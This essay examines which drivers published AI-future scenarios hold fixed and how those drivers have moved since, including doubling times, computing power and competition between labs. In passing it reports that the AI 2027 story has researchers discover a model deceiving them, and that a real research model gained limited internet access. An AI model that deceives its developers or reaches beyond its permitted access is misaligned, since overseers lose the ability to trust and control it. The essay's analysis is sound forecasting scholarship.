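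Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that performed well over the whole range of uncertainty, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures. The benefit came when people chose a strategy, which partly differs from the expectation behind the project. According to *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, a page by the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions describing the research, earlier work suggested that scenarios help people restructure a decision by designing additional and more adaptable options.

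The result supports showing decision makers the futures in which their plan does badly, as scenario discovery is meant to do. Lempert helped to develop robust decision making, but the experiment could have produced evidence against the method. The experiment did not include a two-by-two matrix, and the researchers supplied the uncertainties, so no participant had to decide which drivers were certain. A trial that gave the same decision to groups using the matrix, cross-impact balances and scenario discovery would be more informative, but no such trial seems to exist. For now, the argument for the alternatives rests mainly on what they can represent.

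### Checking one driver at a time

Most groups will not rate 1,890 influences or build a simulation, but they can still test each driver they plan to hold fixed. The costs below are rough estimates for a group like the port's.

| Check | What the port's group would do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| State a probability | Write down the chance that trade growth averages more than 2.6 percent, the rate at which the berth is needed if the neighbour builds | A few minutes |
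| Rate it independently | Rate the uncertainty of trade growth in private before anyone speaks | Ten minutes |
| Assume it has failed | Imagine that it is 2041 and trade has been flat, and explain why | Half an hour |
| Break it in one story | Write a story with flat trade | Days of staff time |
| Set a warning sign and a review date | Decide what would show that growth is failing, and when to look | Some staff time every year |

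Stating a probability is the alternative with the best evidence, though most of that evidence comes from forecasting. Well-trained volunteers in the geopolitical tournament gave good probabilities, and so do weather forecasters, likely because they learn within a day or so whether they were right, as Wright and Goodwin report. The port's group would have to wait until 2041, but it could also forecast next year's trade, which would at least reveal members who are far too sure of themselves. Even a badly calibrated probability is useful, because someone who writes "75 percent" has admitted that the driver should not be in every story without a condition attached.

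Independent rating has weaker support, mainly from O'Brien's review of the Warwick course, but the reasoning is simple. Suppose five members rate the uncertainty of trade growth at 2, 2, 3, 3 and 8 out of ten. The average of 3.6 puts the driver near the settled end of the grid. The person who wrote 8 may know that a large manufacturer plans to move its factory, and might have deferred to the other four in an open discussion. Ross and Ross note that expert panels rarely record dissenting views, and private ratings record them with almost no extra effort.

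Some experimental evidence supports imagining that the driver has already failed. Wright and Goodwin report that in a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people thought of more causes for an event when they looked back on it as if it had already happened. The psychologist Gary Klein later popularised a version of the exercise called the "premortem". The additional causes may not be better ones, and Tetlock's experts became too ready to believe in futures they had imagined in detail. But when nobody in the group has questioned a driver, too much doubt is usually a smaller risk than too little, provided the group returns to its stated probability afterwards.

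Historical examples, such as the Birmingham run without nuclear power, support writing a story that breaks the assumption, but no controlled trial does. This check takes the most work of any on the list, but a group that varies the driver diagonally can do it within the four stories it already planned to write.

The last check continues after the workshop, and groups that use the matrix are likely to skip it. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* has users watch for signs that one of the scenarios is unfolding and track the critical uncertainties. A driver that is the same in every scenario cannot show which one is happening, so nobody watches it. Assumption-based planning, which RAND researchers developed for the US Army, addresses this problem. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those that could fail within its lifetime and would force a change if they did. For each one,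 they choose a "signpost", an event that would warn them of failure, and prepare actions to protect or replace the assumption. The evidence for this method comes mostly from practice.

Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire, in *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, suggest how to find such signs. The group first writes a scenario, then asks what evidence would already be visible if that future were on its way. Rowe and colleagues also warn that people who scan for early signs collect too much information and tend to keep whatever agrees with their beliefs. Writing the signs down in advance makes this selection harder.

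A sign can still be unreliable. Suppose the port treats average trade growth below 1 percent over three years as a warning, and growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the true rate is still 3 percent, the port will get a false warning about one time in four. If trade has really stopped growing, it will get no warning more than a third of the time. Manufacturers' announcements about where they will build factories may be a better sign, because factory locations affect trade growth and the announcements come years before any change in container traffic. The review date should fall before the port signs the main construction contract, since a later warning can save very little of the money.

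## Which drivers AI scenarios hold fixed

Readers can check other people's published scenarios in a similar way, by finding the drivers that stay the same in every story and looking for the reason. Some writers argue that a driver is settled, as Wack did with the oil disruption. Others doubt that it will hold but keep it constant on purpose to make the scenarios easier to use. A driver held constant without explanation is probably fixed by default.

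Government bodies, think tanks and forecasters have published several sets of AI scenarios since the start of 2025, most of them about the world in 2030. One set varies a single driver, and another varies nine.

### The British government's scenarios

GO-Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, in a hurry, for an international summit on AI safety. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) names five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Taking two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty gave 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five.

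GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* replaced that set in June 2026. It treats job losses and the use of AI as separate uncertainties, for a total of six, and scores each from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Capability | Access to models | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
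| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scales cover a narrower range than their numbers suggest. With a capability score of 1, AI systems in 2030 are still substantially more capable than those of mid-2026, and with an adoption score of 1, people still use AI widely. Even with a cooperation score of 5, countries compete over AI and build it into their armed forces. Every scenario therefore includes some growth in capability and some rivalry between states.

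Both sets also leave out any action by the British government, so that departments can add and test their own policies. GO-Science doesn't believe this assumption, though, and says in the first set that it is "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. The omission does little harm as long as the department using the scenarios adds the missing policy.

GO-Science makes a more dangerous assumption in its high-adoption scenarios, which is that Britain keeps its access to the necessary models. It calls this condition highly uncertain, along with several others, such as continued growth in the world's stock of AI chips. In Take-Off the American government makes its closest allies wait several months for the strongest systems, but no scenario cuts Britain off by 2030. A department that builds a service on American models could therefore test its plan against all five scenarios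 without considering the loss of its supplier. By the rough rule *p* × *L* > *C*, a sixth scenario in which Britain loses access would be worth writing even if the chance of that loss were small.

GO-Science offers a partial remedy. It suggests that departments also test their plans against shocks, including the end of trends they expect to continue. Its example is big technology companies falling behind the leading edge of AI. This works much like Shell's phantom scenarios, provided that someone runs the exercise and thinks of the right shock.

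Some drivers change between scenarios only when others do. Both scenarios in which progress slows include a fall in AI companies' market value in 2028, and the three faster scenarios include none. GO-Science argues that a downturn would probably be milder than the 2008 crash, but that is no reason to leave one out of the faster scenarios. Investors could lose money on a technology that works very well, as many did with railways.

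### How a varied driver became a fixed one

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted these scenarios for its own planning. According to GO-Science, the department treated high AI capability as a baseline and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that health planners need to ask how the health system will deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether advanced AI will exist.

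That makes sense for some decisions. A hospital network that is too slow for today's AI tools needs an upgrade however AI develops. But a plan to train fewer radiologists depends on how good AI becomes at reading scans, and the department dropped both scenarios in which progress slows. GO-Science's instructions are to test a policy against all five scenarios. AI capability is one of the most important uncertainties in the parent set, so a reader who saw only the department's version would get a very different idea of what is settled.

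### One driver at four speeds

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), varies only the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In its slowest scenario, the best systems of 2030 are much like those of 2025. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

The paper makes its scenarios concrete with a measure from the American research organisation METR. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. For software tasks, this length had been doubling every seven months. The scenarios differ in how that doubling continues. The number of doublings in the table is a rough calculation for the 56 months from October 2025, when the paper's evidence ends, to mid-2030.

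| Scenario | Assumption about doubling | Doublings by mid-2030 | Length of software task in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling | 1 | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each takes 30 percent longer than the last | 4 to 5 | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Each takes the same time | 8 | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each comes 10 percent faster than the last | About 15 | More than a month |

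This is a wide range, but three of the four scenarios start from the same seven-month doubling time. If the starting doubling time were four months, progress at a constant rate would produce 14 doublings, almost as many as the accelerating scenario. The accelerating formula also cannot be extended far. Its doubling times add up to at most 70 months (7 ÷ 0.1), so it gives tasks of infinite length by the summer of 2031.

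Hobbs and colleagues do not specify what causes each pace of AI progress. Progress might stall because larger models stop improving, investors withdraw, the public objects, or a government intervenes. Leaving the causes open avoids false certainty, but it makes the scenarios harder to plan with. A health service would face different problems if its AI supplier went bankrupt than if the supplier were thriving but had no better model to sell.

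They are more careful with another assumption. All four main scenarios keep the relative progress of different abilities close to current trends, so language stays ahead of robotics. The writers state this openly and then add eight variants, most of which show what happens if the assumption is wrong. In one, AI becomes much better at reasoning but still can't remember what it learns on the job. In another, robots improve faster than expected. The last two variants take the fastest scenario further.

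### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, finished the content of *Advanced AI Possible Futures* in April 2025. It began with 25 candidate drivers and kept nine. It dropped some because other drivers mostly determine them, and others because they matter mainly through their effect on something else. This sorting is the most explicit in any of these works because the think tank published the rejected drivers and its reasons.

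Each of the nine became a question with a yes-or-no answer:

- Can AI agents reliably do simple office work on their own?
- Can AI speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does a reliable method exist for making very capable AI share its developer's goals?
- Is America's lead over China less than a year?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of everyone else?
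- Can anyone download a very powerful model?
- Have America and China both launched huge national AI projects to beat each other?
- Have at least 20 countries and regions, including America, China and the European Union, agreed to limit development?

Nine such questions have 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, possible sets of answers. The team worked through pairs and triplets of answers, discarding those it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One rule removed every future in which America and China race each other with national projects even though AI cannot yet speed up AI research. Another removed every future with neither automated research nor a method for controlling very capable AI, because the lack of control would then matter less. These two rules together removed 192 of the 512. The team grouped the remaining futures into about ten stories, which became five scenarios with two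 endings each.

A third rule excluded futures in which powerful downloadable models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. The Centre for Future Generations says such a future is not unlikely. It left these futures out because they are less useful for policy and because it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. Someone who reads only the finished scenarios could easily conclude that releasing a powerful model always leads to disaster.

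Adoption was not among the final nine drivers. The team classed rapid uptake, defined as more than a billion weekly users, as a consequence of how capable and safe AI is and how hard developers compete. It classed job losses as a consequence too. Adoption can still differ between the scenarios, but only as a result of other factors.

Computing power also differs between the scenarios. The largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5 in the fastest. Five years at those rates would make training runs about 100 times larger in the slowest scenario and 500 times larger in the fastest. The team reduces all the rates over time because it expects shortages of electricity, chips and data.

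### Two-driver sets

The scenarios in the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) form a two-by-two matrix. Its axes are AI advancement and workforce readiness, according to the Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026). In "supercharged progress", AI advances exponentially and workers are ready for it. In the "age of displacement", AI advances just as fast but workers are not ready. In the other two scenarios, AI progress is incremental.

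The two axes may not be independent. The faster AI advances, the less time workers have to retrain, so fast progress with a well-prepared workforce could be much less likely than fast progress without one. The axes leave out everything else, including who owns the strongest models and how governments respond. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) also describes a different set of four scenarios. In one, countries trade mainly with allies and technology has less effect. The Forum evidently regards relations between states as uncertain, but a company that uses only the jobs matrix would not have to think about them.

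RAND's 2025 study of general AI and national power has eight scenarios, which differ in how centralised the technology's development is and who gains from it. The study is about how general AI would change the balance of power, so it largely takes the technology's development for granted. That suits the question, but a defence ministry would need other scenarios to decide how much to spend on preparing for general AI.

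### One detailed story, and one argument against it

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. AI systems take over more and more of its research, each generation speeds up work on the next, and China steals one of the models. In the autumn of 2027 researchers find signs that the newest system is deceiving them. A committee of company leaders and government officials must then decide whether to slow down, and the story has a separate ending for each decision.

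The two endings share everything up to that point, so AI research is automated on the same schedule in both. The writers supported this choice with separate forecasts, which readers can check, of computing power, of when AI would match the best human programmers, and of how fast progress would go afterwards. The Centre for Future Generations used their estimate that the leading company's computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year as a reference for its own figures. The leading company's advantage over its rivals is a different kind of assumption, because the writers invented that company, OpenBrain, partly to avoid singling out a real firm.

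Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, take nearly the opposite position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The essay, though not a set of scenarios, also treats a driver as settled. It argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, however quickly the technology improves. Inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting organisations to change how they work are separate steps, each with its own limit on speed. Electricity took decades to raise factory output because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines before they gained much from it.

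Their argument identifies a cause and a known mechanism, which most trend lines lack, but it also assumes that nothing will interrupt the mechanism, which is doubtful. Factory owners had to buy and install electric motors, while office workers can start using a new AI model through software already on their computers. AI might also help organisations reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can start using a tool quickly without using it for much, and that firms are slowest to adopt AI where mistakes do the most harm.

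### The drivers side by side

The table compares the five scenario works that vary or fix several drivers. "Argued" means that the writers hold the driver constant and give evidence, and "by choice" that they hold it constant for convenience. "Linked" means that the driver moves with another, "open" that the writers allow several possibilities without writing a scenario for each, and "absent" that the driver plays no part in the scenarios. Readers will tend to assume that an absent driver stays as it is today, which fixes it by default. The same can happen to drivers off the Forum's axes.

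| Driver | GO-Science (2026 set) | Hobbs and colleagues | Centre for Future Generations | World Economic Forum | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability growth | Varied, but it continues until at least 2028 | Varied, starting from a stall | Varied | Varied | Argued: very fast |
| Computing power | Linked to pace | Open | Linked to the story | Off the axes | Argued |
| AI doing AI research | Linked to pace | Linked to pace | Varied | Off the axes | Argued: automated in 2027 |
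| Competition between companies | Varied | Open | Varied | Off the axes | By choice: one leader |
| Competition between states | Varied, but rivalry never ends | Open | Varied | Off the axes | A race until the endings split |
| Public access to the strongest models | Varied | Absent | Varied | Off the axes | Restricted until the endings split |
| Government action | By choice: none from Britain | Open | Varied: treaty or no treaty | Off the axes | Varied: the endings split here |
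| Speed of adoption | Varied, but use is always wide | Open | Linked to other drivers | Off the axes | Fast in both endings |

No driver is the same in every work, so none is as settled as the ages of the port's crane operators. Someone who read only *AI 2027* might regard automated AI research as nearly certain by 2027, while someone who read only the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios would see it as a question with two possible answers.

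### Where the writers contradict each other

The clearest disagreement is about whether progress could stop. Hobbs and colleagues include a scenario in which it plateaus. Some of the experts they consulted thought this plausible, although those experts expected something between slower and continued progress. GO-Science, writing eight months after the OECD paper's evidence ends, has no such scenario. In both of its slow scenarios, progress continues until 2028 and then slows.

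GO-Science had some reason for this. By its own figures, AI could already complete software tasks of about 12 hours in February 2026, three times the length in the OECD's scenario of stalled progress for 2030, so a plateau at the 2025 level was out of date. But this only shows that the lowest scenario should start from the 2026 level, not that progress will continue beyond it. GO-Science also argues that even after a sharp slowdown, developers could keep finding better ways to build existing AI into products. That is a good reason to expect some improvement, but a weak reason to expect substantially more capable systems.

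They also disagree about what an arms race requires. The Centre for Future Generations assumes that America and China would not launch rival national projects unless AI could speed up its own research. GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario is nearly a counterexample. In it, AI only partly speeds up research, but the world has largely split into American and Chinese spheres, with export controls and a conflict in East Asia. Governments have also raced to develop technologies that did not improve themselves, such as rockets. The Centre's rule therefore looks too strict, and it removed a quarter of all the combinations.

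Accounts of AI's future differ in whether they hold the speed of adoption fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor assume it will be slow, the Centre for Future Generations treats it as a result of other drivers, and GO-Science varies it. GO-Science uses the same historical comparison as Narayanan and Kapoor, electrification, in only one of its five scenarios, Slow Burn, where firms adopt AI at about that pace. Firms adopt AI at the pace of the internet in Open Frontier and at the pace of smartphones in Augmented Growth.

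Yet GO-Science has no scenario that combines the world Narayanan and Kapoor describe with very fast improvement in AI, which would mean a high score for capability and a low one for adoption. The first GO-Science set had a scenario like this, with 5 for capability and 2 for use, but the 2026 set merged it into Take-Off, where adoption scores 4. GO-Science gave overlapping themes as the reason for the merger, and it says in its list of limitations that strong AI and low adoption could occur together.

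### How the writers defend their choices

All these writers can reasonably argue that nobody can read a scenario for every combination of drivers. GO-Science, the Centre for Future Generations and the OECD paper also state that their scenarios are not predictions, and none of the three gives probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues think the uncertainty is too great to assign them. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning them but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think through each future instead of asking which was most likely. GO-Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its work.

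Leaving out probabilities makes sense for individual scenarios, but it means readers can't tell how sure the writers are of what all the scenarios share. GO-Science could say how likely it thinks a substantial rise in capability by 2030 is without giving a probability for the Take-Off scenario. For most purposes, 95 percent would be high enough to justify leaving out a plateau in capability, but 75 percent would not.

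The AI Futures Project has a different defence. Its writers argue that a concrete story makes them face questions they could avoid in a general discussion, such as who knows about a dangerous model and who can order a halt. They give their probabilities in separate forecasts. A story also gives critics something definite to attack, unlike a vague set of four futures. But the story reaches many more people than the forecasts do, and both of its endings have the same date for automated research. A third ending in which AI research proves hard to automate would have shown those readers that the date is uncertain.

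Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make society more resilient, partly because such policies should still help if their own view of AI turns out to be wrong. A confident forecast does less damage when the plan does not depend on it. The port could do something similar by building half a berth.

Agreement between these works is weaker evidence than it appears, because some people and organisations contributed to more than one of them. Hamish Hobbs, the lead author of the OECD paper, also contributed to the Centre's scenarios and advised GO-Science on its 2026 set. Two members of the AI Futures Project gave the Centre feedback. One of the OECD's nine interviewees worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped write the GO-Science scenarios. This overlap probably improved the work, since people who know the field caught each other's mistakes. But if they all shared a mistaken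 assumption about AI, they would probably not have noticed it.

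## How the fixed drivers of AI scenarios have behaved since

In December 2026 the oldest of these scenarios, *AI 2027*, was twenty months old, and the newest, GO-Science's second set, was six months old. Most of them describe 2030, so nobody can say yet which came closest. But some of their fixed drivers have already moved faster than the writers assumed, others have moved more slowly, and a few have moved as assumed so far.

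### The doubling time that three scenarios shared

In March 2025 METR estimated that the length of the software tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months, on average, since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026. Over two years, the shorter doubling time would multiply task length by about 100 rather than about 11.

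| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR, March 2025) | 3.4 | 11-fold |
| 4.4 months (rate during 2025, as measured that August) | 5.4 | 42-fold |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 6.7 | 102-fold |

Hobbs and colleagues started three of the four OECD scenarios from a doubling time of seven months. In the one where progress simply continues, task length reaches about 585 hours in mid-2030, eight doublings from the 2 hours 17 minutes of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In its November update, METR estimates up to 27 hours for public models. At one doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach 585 hours in about sixteen months, in the spring of 2028. The three scenarios therefore seem to have wrongly fixed this driver at too slow a rate.

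The doubling time of AI time horizons is more reliable than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long METR's tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could shift the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, but that above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Early models could therefore gain several doublings easily, and the long-run average doubling time combines these with harder ones.

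Anchoring could explain why the OECD writers kept the seven-month rate. They varied how the rate would change but not its starting value, although a faster figure was already public. In August 2025, two months before the paper's evidence ends, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

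But the choice of a six-year average also has an innocent explanation. It is cautious when the alternative is eight months of data, and many people who followed AI closely were disappointed that summer. Greenblatt had thought that models might reach eight-hour tasks by then. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion thread, took GPT-5's result as strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*. The OECD writers should have tried a second starting rate, but their paper doesn't show whether bias was the reason they didn't.

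### A correction that may have gone too far

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, forecast how long a task the best AI model would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. The best measured model could do so for five-hour tasks at that point. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours because the trend might have been speeding up, and gave a 60 percent chance that the true figure would fall between 15 and 40. Cotra revised the forecast seven weeks later.

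In February METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could handle tasks that take about 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. Cotra called the January forecast "much too conservative" and guessed over 100 hours instead.

In March the January forecast looked like textbook anchoring, since Cotra had started from a trend and adjusted only slightly. But by late November METR's best figure was 27 hours, and another six weeks at the new doubling time would bring it to about 35, which is within the January range and about a third of the March guess. The comparison isn't exact, because the March guess was for the older tasks and METR had added harder ones, but the January forecast may have been the better one. Availability bias would explain the March revision as well as anchoring explained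 the January forecast, because one impressive model can pull an estimate too high.

### What the scored forecasts got wrong

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament on threats to humanity's survival. The participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores AI later reached on several other tests.

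ChatGPT came out after the tournament closed, so the forecasters lacked some important information. That can't fully explain their low estimates, because the specialists had no more news than the superforecasters and still gave the gold medal almost four times the probability. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which works well for wars and elections but leads to low estimates for a driver that grows exponentially. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and more machines removing carbon dioxide from the air than the world had by 2024, so a general habit of underpredicting change can't explain both errors.

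*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75 percent on newer data. At those rates, the twenty months since *AI 2027* was published would have covered thirteen to fifteen months of the scenario. They judged that most of the descriptive predictions were on pace.

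People grading their own scenario have reason to be generous, and the choice of average affects the result here. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75 percent for the original data, with a median of 84 percent. But Lifland and Kokotajlo report these higher figures alongside the lower ones, and call the higher ones a worse indicator.

In a note added to *AI 2027* (2025) in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AI that matches human abilities across the board, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. Because the story's schedule was faster than their median forecasts, it is harder to call them overconfident than the story suggests.

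They have since revised their forecasts in both directions. The table covers two milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is the equivalent for research, measured against the best human researchers in the world.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The story automates AI research in 2027 |
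| Around the start of 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Little change; Kokotajlo gives the superhuman researcher a 50 percent chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect the superhuman researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |

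The April revision had several causes. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 in response to new information. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task that an automated coder would have to handle, from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. This second change is more exposed to availability bias, since it rests on an impression of the latest model.

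The forecasters worried about their dependence on METR's chart. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, and they added methods based on programmers' speed and on revenue. The chart had become the usual way to talk about the pace of AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it many people's first introduction to the argument that AI will be a big deal. Drivers without a famous chart to bring them to mind, such as how well AI handles a vague request, are easy to leave out.

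### More computing power, but smaller models than outsiders thought

*AI 2027* assumed that the leading company's computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year. That has held up well so far. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against 433 million in all of 2023. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power because chips get better, but computing power clearly kept rising.

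Many people also assumed that stronger models need ever larger training runs. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's summary, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, which make better use of the same computing power.

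The same data include three models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, that predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training. Their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities still rose from 130 to 133 to 140, because the company had improved the later stage, in which a model learns from trial and error. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates this effect for models that anyone can download. Among those that predict text equally well, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as among the best open models.

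"Computing power" covers two drivers, the amount a company buys and the amount needed to train one strong model. Scenario writers who put them under one heading implied that they would move together. But companies use computing power for experiments and serving customers as well as for training, so spending can keep rising while training runs stay modest.

This matters most for plans that rely on large training runs being easy to spot. The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an international slowdown in which governments monitor the big computing clusters. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that the plan lets developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that only monitored clusters could use them. If less computing power is enough, a hidden project becomes easier. Vladimir Nesov replied that the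 danger depends on what the riskiest models need. Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and that newer methods would cut this to 10<sup>26</sup>, which is still a lot. Kaplan's statement also covers only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more.

Regulators have made the same assumption by setting legal thresholds as a number of computing operations. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after about two years a developer could stay under a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and build what would have taken 10<sup>27</sup> when the limit was set. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that such a limit can miss capable models. Since June the company has recommended a threshold a tenth as high, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*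 (2026).

Secrecy seems to explain this mistake better than availability bias does. AI companies hide their training figures from competitors, so even careful outsiders had to guess. Nesov had estimated that the hardware behind one group of Claude models was about 50,000 advanced chips, and halved the estimate after the disclosure. Availability bias may still have contributed, because data centres are easier to picture than algorithms.

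It would also be a mistake to treat the present growth rate of spending as fixed. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres' electricity use would rise from about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 1,000 in 2030, or less than 16 percent a year. It also reported delays in connecting new sites to the grid and shortages of memory and power equipment. More efficient chips can make up part of the difference, but probably not enough to sustain fourfold growth for long. The Centre for Future Generations assumed that growth rates would fall over time, which looks right.

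### Companies that chose to slow down

AI scenarios treat rivalry as fixed more often than any other driver, but in 2026 the leading companies slowed themselves down several times. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

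Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions) (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

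A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had given away a different advantage by publishing the company's internal measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him admitting that this gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Pachocki thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

These decisions may have changed little so far. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimates of how long different measures would hold things up:

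| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks, for full automation of AI research |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months, for full automation of AI research |

The six-week delay slows progress by only an estimated few days because research continues during it. If much of the recent progress comes from algorithms, as Kaplan says, a company can lose six weeks of training and still improve its next model. The estimate comes from a model with many assumptions, and Lifland suspects that it is slightly too low. Even if the true figure were three times as high, Amodei's "very substantial" delay would slow progress by little more than a week. People who assumed in 2025 that AI companies would keep racing have been roughly right about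 the speed, but wrong to think that the companies had no choice.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what builders and governments choose. Yet it also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Calling it infeasible implies that nobody has a choice about it, even though "undesirable" is a judgement about a choice. The essay adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so at least one company could stop. Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate a slowdown with China.

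The race also fails the test for a predetermined element, because no past event makes it continue and governments could interrupt it. The best argument for treating it as predetermined is the one Wack used for Iran, that anyone in the same position would act the same way. This argument has some force, since a company that stops alone may lose to a rival. But two companies in that position have now acted slightly differently, and an agreement between them would change their position.

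Incentives are a more likely explanation for this error than overconfidence. Executives who describe the race as unstoppable have an excuse for joining it, and a scenario writer who interviews people in the industry will often hear it described that way.

### How far AI has taken over AI research

In *AI 2027*, AI automates AI research in 2027, while the Centre for Future Generations asks whether AI can speed it up at least threefold. In November 2026 METR reported on developments inside Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it.

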